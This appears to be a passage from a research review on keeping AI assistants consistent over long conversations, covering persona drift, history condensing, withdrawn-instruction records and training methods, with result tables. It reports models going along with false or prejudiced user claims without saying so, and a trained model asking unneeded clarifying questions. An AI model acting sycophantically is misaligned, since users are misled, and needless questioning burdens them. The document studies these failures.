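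People sometimes go along with a claim they know to be false, as Bob did with Alice's martini. Stalnaker thinks this is reasonable because the drink doesn't matter to the conversation, and correcting her would only interrupt it. Judging by its reasoning, DeepSeek's reply about the stoplights was also acceptance without belief, but the false claim was the whole subject of that conversation. The user couldn't tell that the model was only going along with it.

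An assistant can also adopt a belief without asserting it. In one SPINE conversation, the simulated user insisted that Vietnamese people are generally thieves. The model didn't endorse this, but it advised the user to act as if everyone in the country were out to get them. The strict definition of collapse excluded such advice, which the researchers recorded separately. The Lisbon assistant would do the same if it disagreed about the visa but then added a consulate appointment to the plan as a necessary step.

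The *FIGS* results suggest that models can acknowledge a user without agreeing, though not always by default. Telling models to put accuracy first made them colder. With that instruction, Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate for sycophancy fell from 64% to 7%, but in the scenarios that tested support, it ignored or misrepresented what the user had shared 42% of the time, up from 5.5%. With a prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, the two rates were 25% and about 1%. The researchers tuned this prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

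Once the assistant has openly disagreed, it doesn't have to repeat itself in every message, because both parties now know about the disagreement. But compaction and note-taking have to preserve it. If a memory system shortens the exchange to "Swiss colleague needs a visa", the next session will start from a claim that the assistant never accepted. LangMem made a similar mistake when it recorded an unanswered suggestion about audiobooks as a preference.

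## What keeps behavior steady over many turns?

To help the Lisbon assistant stick to vegetarian meals, the lower budget and its own answer about visas, a developer can change the text the model receives, for example by having the user restate every requirement in a final message or by adding the RIFTS prompt's advice on when to ask questions. The developer can also keep an explicit record, such as the Grounding Layer's ledger of agreements or the list of fields that Dokme and Heck's controller checks before a search. Other options are to change the model's training or to alter its computation while it runs, as split-softmax and activation capping do.

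### Repeating the instruction

The simplest fix is to repeat an instruction before the model drifts too far from it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* tested the timing and wording of such reminders in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four messages, the same four models, without seeing the persona, rated how strongly the latest messages showed 18 ADHD symptoms. Total scores could range from 0 to 54.

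The researchers compared three kinds of reminder, each of which stayed in the model's input for only one reply: the full persona description, a two-sentence note to remember it, and a specific correction. A monitoring model wrote the correction after comparing each symptom's latest rating with its first. Reminders came either on a fixed schedule, three times per conversation, or whenever the total had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value.

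| Reminder | Timing | Slowed the decline by | Average score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 7.6 |
| Two-sentence note | Fixed | 22% | 10.9 |
| Two-sentence note | When drift appears | 27% | 10.6 |
| Full persona | Fixed | 35% | 13.2 |
| Full persona | When drift appears | 38% | 12.9 |
| Specific correction | When drift appears | 87% | 18.9 |

All versions started at 26 to 28 points, and none of the reminders stopped the drift. Waiting for drift to appear before sending a reminder had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule. It also used more reminders, with the median conversation triggering four or five fixed-text reminders instead of three. Each reminder's effect wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, the score stayed roughly level between two ratings when there was a reminder between them, and fell by about 5 points when there wasn't.

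The measured benefit of specific corrections is probably too high. The monitoring model saw the ratings for each symptom and wrote instructions to return them to their starting values, and the same ratings then measured success. The instructions may have improved the student's questionnaire ratings more than its consistency with the character. Still, the idea is easy to apply to an assistant. For example, a message that the last two replies left out the running total gives the model more specific information about what to fix than a second copy of the system prompt does.

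### Condensing the history

Condensing the conversation, unlike adding reminders, makes it shorter, and may also remove wrong guesses from the assistant's earlier replies. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) replaces four exchanges at a time with one shorter exchange, working in the background so the user doesn't have to wait. A language model does the condensing, guided by worked examples of when to keep the user's exact words, when to merge several messages, and when to drop one. A simple rule cancels the condensing if the user has supplied a lot of text and the assistant's replies keep returning to the same details.

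In conversations of ten exchanges, this method shortened the history by up to 72%. On the math problems that Laban and colleagues had split into pieces, Llama 3.3 70B scored 84.8% with the condensed history of 354 tokens and 83.5% with the full history of 1,260. The method helped most, by up to 7 points, when the researchers inserted messages related to the subject but irrelevant to the task.

Singh and colleagues report gains across 13 models, including GPT-5, in conversations of six or more exchanges. But in their main comparison over ten datasets, the difference could be due to chance. On database queries, the score rose by 2.5 points, but condensing shortened the average history by only one token, so it can hardly explain the increase. The evidence that condensing shortens the text is much stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

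Condensing can also do harm. When the researchers switched off the rule that cancels condensing, scores fell from 0.18 to 0.09 for captioning tables and from 0.13 to 0.08 for summarizing documents. A plain request for a summary did worse than the worked examples, often because the summary left out the user's instructions.

Such losses are hard to spot because the summary may contain nothing false. When *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* checked 269 instructions that were still in force at compaction, the summary contradicted only three of them. The rest either survived or were missing. Wang and colleagues therefore extract lasting constraints and store them separately from the summary. That protects an instruction from the summarizer, but the software must then also detect when the user withdraws it.

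### A record of what the user has withdrawn

ReBIND, the system presented in *Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026), keeps track of withdrawn instructions outside the model. It turns each instruction into an entry with a small program that checks whether a reply follows it. If the user withdraws the instruction, the entry stays in the record as a "tombstone" but no longer binds the model. Before the model answers, ReBIND compiles the instructions still in force into a single specification, much as a careful user would when starting a new chat.

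Zhu tested this on Python programming tasks. The user asked for two, five or eight extra empty functions, then withdrew one request after some unrelated messages. Qwen3-8B still wrote the withdrawn function in 1.1% of cases with two requests, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight.

These relapses are evidence against two of the rival explanations. The model wrote code only once, at the end, so it can't have been imitating its own earlier code. It also relapsed about as often right after the withdrawal as several messages later, which doesn't fit the idea that the withdrawal loses influence as more messages follow it.

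With the compiled specification, the withdrawn function didn't appear in any of 2,968 replies. A simpler fix achieved part of this improvement. In a separate comparison, the model returned to the withdrawn request in 13.5% of replies without a reminder and in 8.7% with one added sentence saying the user had withdrawn it. An irrelevant sentence of similar length made no difference, so the content of the reminder mattered.

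The full system used 49% more tokens. It also caused more formatting errors, raising the share of replies with code that the software couldn't read from 0.2% to 6.0%. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never relapsed in about 600 replies each, even without any record, so a record couldn't help them here. They may still relapse on harder material, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in Ye and colleagues' tests.

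ReBIND also needs a program to check each instruction. That program is easy to write when the instruction is to add an extra function, but hard to write when the instruction is to be courteous.

### Can the model keep the record itself?

In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) tried to teach a model to maintain this kind of record as part of its reply. They used formatting rules that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. In each scripted conversation, the user adds, amends and revokes rules, and in half of them the user also changes the subject and later returns. Software computes the correct record after every message, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

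Suppose the Lisbon user wants a packing list:

| The user's message | Type of edit | Rules in force | Withdrawn rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bullet points and no commas, please | Add | Three bullets, no commas | None |
| Make it five bullet points | Amend | Five bullets, no commas | Three bullets |
| Commas are fine after all | Revoke | Five bullets | Three bullets, no commas |
| What's the weather like in May? | None | Five bullets | Three bullets, no commas |
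| Now add things for the beach | None | Five bullets | Three bullets, no commas |

If the last reply has five bullet points and no commas, its persistence score is 1/1 = 1, because it follows the only rule in force. Its relapse score is 1/2 = 0.5, because it also follows one of the two withdrawn rules. The relapse score includes only rules that the model seldom satisfies by accident.

Before any training, Varshney and Yadav ran Llama 3.1 8B through 240 conversations. The model dropped valid rules more often as the conversation went on, with persistence falling steadily from 0.887 at its first turn to 0.653 at its eighth. Part of this may be due to the growing number of rules, since a conversation starts with one or two and can have three in force later. The model didn't return to withdrawn rules more often over time, and relapse stayed between 0.09 and 0.13 after each edit.

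Prompting the model to write down the current rules before each reply made results worse. Average persistence fell from 0.793 to 0.587, and relapse rose from 0.109 to 0.162. The model's record was correct only 0.3% of the time. The model omitted rules, invented others from the subject of the task, and always left the list of withdrawn rules empty, which gave it a second, wrong set of instructions to follow.

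### Recording a withdrawal without obeying it

The researchers then trained the model in two stages. It first learned to write the correct record of a conversation and to answer when given that record. Next, it produced its own records and replies in new conversations, and the researchers trained it further on the turns where the record was exactly correct and the reply followed every rule in force and no withdrawn rule.

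In new conversations with familiar kinds of rules, the trained model wrote an exactly correct record of the rules, including withdrawn ones, on 92% of turns. Yet it relapsed into following withdrawn rules more than twice as often as the untrained model (0.258 compared with 0.110). For example, it could list the ban on commas as withdrawn and then still write a reply without commas.

Varshney and Yadav attribute this to the filter removing relapses from the training examples without ever marking one as wrong. They argue that practice at following rules made the model better at following any rule it had received, including those no longer in force. A version they trained only on rules in single messages, with no records or withdrawals, also relapsed more often than the untrained model, which supports their explanation.

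They therefore added a third stage in which the model learned from pairs of its own replies to the same message, one good and one bad. In about 70% of the pairs, the bad reply followed a withdrawn rule and the good one passed every check. In the rest, the bad reply broke a rule still in force. Training made the good reply more likely relative to the bad one. This stage needed only 931 pairs and took 17 minutes on two graphics processors.

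The next table covers 300 held-out conversations, which included six kinds of rule that were not in the model's training data. A conversation counts as a success only if every reply follows all the current rules and no withdrawn ones.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Persistence | Relapse | Successful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.799 | 0.130 | 29% |
| Untrained, with a perfect external record | 0.877 | 0.148 | 39% |
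| After two stages of training | 0.853 | 0.246 | 33% |
| After all three stages | 0.834 | 0.094 | 37% |

The third stage didn't make the records more accurate, so the improvement must come from how the model replied. Relapse hardly changed (0.242) when the labels on the pairs were deliberately scrambled, and it rose to 0.284 when the pairs dealt only with rules still in force, so the model needed examples of relapse that training marked as wrong.

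When these unfamiliar rules were mixed in, the model's record was correct only about half the time, compared with roughly 90% for familiar rules. Learning to keep a record of one set of rules therefore carried over poorly to others.

### Why didn't a perfect record prevent relapse?

The software that generated the conversations produced the perfect record in the table, inserting the current rules before each user message. Relapse was still 0.148, whereas ReBIND's compiled specification had eliminated it. This is most likely because ReBIND's specification replaced the conversation, while here the transcript still contained the withdrawn rules. Dokme and Heck's masking experiments fit this explanation, because hiding an outdated value from the model corrected many of its errors.

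Naming the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading sharply raised relapse, to 0.380. Chen and colleagues found something similar when they reminded models of a suggestion the user had never accepted. But Zhu's one-sentence note about a withdrawal reduced relapse, so the effect of mentioning an old instruction evidently depends on the model, the task or the wording. Developers who add such notes should test them on their own assistant.

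The training also made the model worse at following ordinary instructions. Its score on IFEval, which tests instructions in single messages, fell from 72.5% to 66.0%, and its third-turn score on Multi-IF, where instructions only accumulate, fell from 40.0% to 33.6%. Averaging the trained and original weights equally nearly restored the IFEval score and raised the Multi-IF score slightly above its original level, but it also brought relapse back up to 0.152. Varshney and Yadav didn't try the obvious alternative of mixing ordinary instructions into the training.

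The reduction in relapse mostly held up in further tests. The relapse rate fell from 0.230 to 0.144 on Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.168 to 0.134 with newly worded requests. A second training run on Llama lowered it from 0.124 to 0.097, a difference that could be chance. All of these results concern formatting rules in scripted conversations with small models. A budget or a promise affects many parts of a reply, and no simple program can check them all.

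### Rewarding what happens later

Preference training usually judges each reply on its own. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead scores a reply by the conversation that follows it. A simulated user and the model continue the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. Each continuation gets a score for how well the task went and how engaging a judge found the conversation, minus a penalty for length. The reply's reward is the average score across its continuations. A question that leads to a better document can therefore earn a higher reward than an immediate draft.

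Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the same model given a prompt that encouraged questions. They report an 18.5% average gain in task performance, but this is relative to low starting scores. Accuracy on difficult math problems, for example, rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. Their study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant is more persuasive. Users of the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% faster than users of the original model.

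The trained model also asked questions it didn't need to ask. On a separate test, it asked for clarification of 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. One participant complained of having to repeat information.

In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) also train on whole conversations and reward the final answer. In a tenth of the main training conversations, they withhold part of the task and reward the model for declining to answer. The conversations start short and get longer as the model improves.

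Before this training, Qwen3-8B's average score on tasks given in pieces was 62.6% of its score when it received all the pieces at once, and afterwards it was 75.1%. The model also recognized 73.4% of unsolvable tasks, up from 33.5%. Most of the practice has to be on solvable tasks. When the researchers withheld information in half of a smaller model's practice conversations, it declined nearly every task it should have, but its score on solvable tasks given in pieces fell to 27.4% of its score when it received all the pieces at once.

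The same approach can train a model to stay in character. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to play patients, students and chat partners. Untrained models broke character, for example by having a depressed patient recover after a single reply. A judge model checked whether each line fitted the assigned persona, and its verdict served as the reward. The training reduced inconsistency by more than 55%, and the gain lasted in longer conversations.

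This reward penalizes warranted change as well as drift. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that a patient who gradually feels better because the counselor's advice is good would lose points. A similar reward might discourage an assistant from admitting a mistake about visas.

### Learning to ignore its own mistakes

An assistant's early guesses remain in the transcript, and the model may build on them even after the user has supplied the missing facts. To test this, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, took conversations in which Qwen2.5 7B had received a task in pieces. They kept every user message, deleted all the model's earlier replies, and had the model answer the last message again.

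| Task | With its earlier replies | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 16.8% | 54.5% |
| Math problems | 60.2% | 78.0% |
| Database queries | 38.2% | 43.2% |
| Python functions | 74.4% | 79.9% |

This is strong evidence that a model's own replies can cause it to make mistakes later. It also helps explain why GPT-4o still did worse after a final recap of every fact than when it got all the facts in one message. The gain on tool calls may come partly from scoring only the final reply, since a model that no longer has its earlier calls in context has to make them all again.

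Deleting the assistant's replies isn't practical in most conversations. If the Lisbon user asked to add a dinner to the plan, the model couldn't see the plan or its earlier promise to keep a running total. Zheng and colleagues delete the replies only during training. The model responds with the full transcript in view, and training shifts its probabilities for each token towards those of a copy that can't see the earlier replies. For the final answer, the copy also receives the whole task at once.

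After this training, Qwen2.5 7B's average score on tasks given in pieces rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, while its score on tasks given in full barely changed (79.3% to 78.6%). Llama 3.1 8B improved by about as much. The researchers trained a separate add-on for each task, but a single add-on for all four tasks also worked. They tested only tasks with one right answer, where little in the assistant's earlier replies is worth keeping. Models trained to rely less on their earlier replies might also be less consistent with commitments made in them, which this study didn't measure.

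### Comparing the repairs

The effects below come from different tests, so they can't be ranked against each other. Nearly all the training results come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and stronger assistants may improve less.

| Study | Repair | Effect | Cost or limit | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompting Against Persona Drift* | Text: repeat the full persona | Drift 35–38% slower | Wears off within a few messages | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.6 35B |
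| *Prompting Against Persona Drift* | Text: correct specific behavior | Drift 87% slower | Needs constant monitoring; same scale guides and scores it | The same four |
| Singh and colleagues | Text: condense the history | Up to 72% less history, similar accuracy | Can lose details | 13 models, including GPT-5 |
| Zhu | Record: compile the rules in force | No relapse in 2,968 replies | 49% more tokens; more unreadable code | Qwen3-8B; two stronger models never relapsed without it |
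| Varshney and Yadav | Training: keep a record and learn from relapses | Relapse from 0.130 to 0.094 | Worse at other instructions | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B |
| Wu and colleagues | Training: reward later turns | Users 17.6% more satisfied | Unneeded questions | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Li and colleagues | Training: reward correct answers and justified refusals to answer | Score in pieces from 62.6% to 75.1% of the score with all pieces at once | Too much practice at declining ruins it | Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, Qwen2.5 7B |
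| Abdulhai and colleagues | Training: reward staying in character | Over 55% less inconsistency | May punish justified change | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Zheng and colleagues | Training: rely less on earlier replies | Score on tasks in pieces from 52.8% to 66.1% | Effect on promises unknown | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Llama 3.1 8B |
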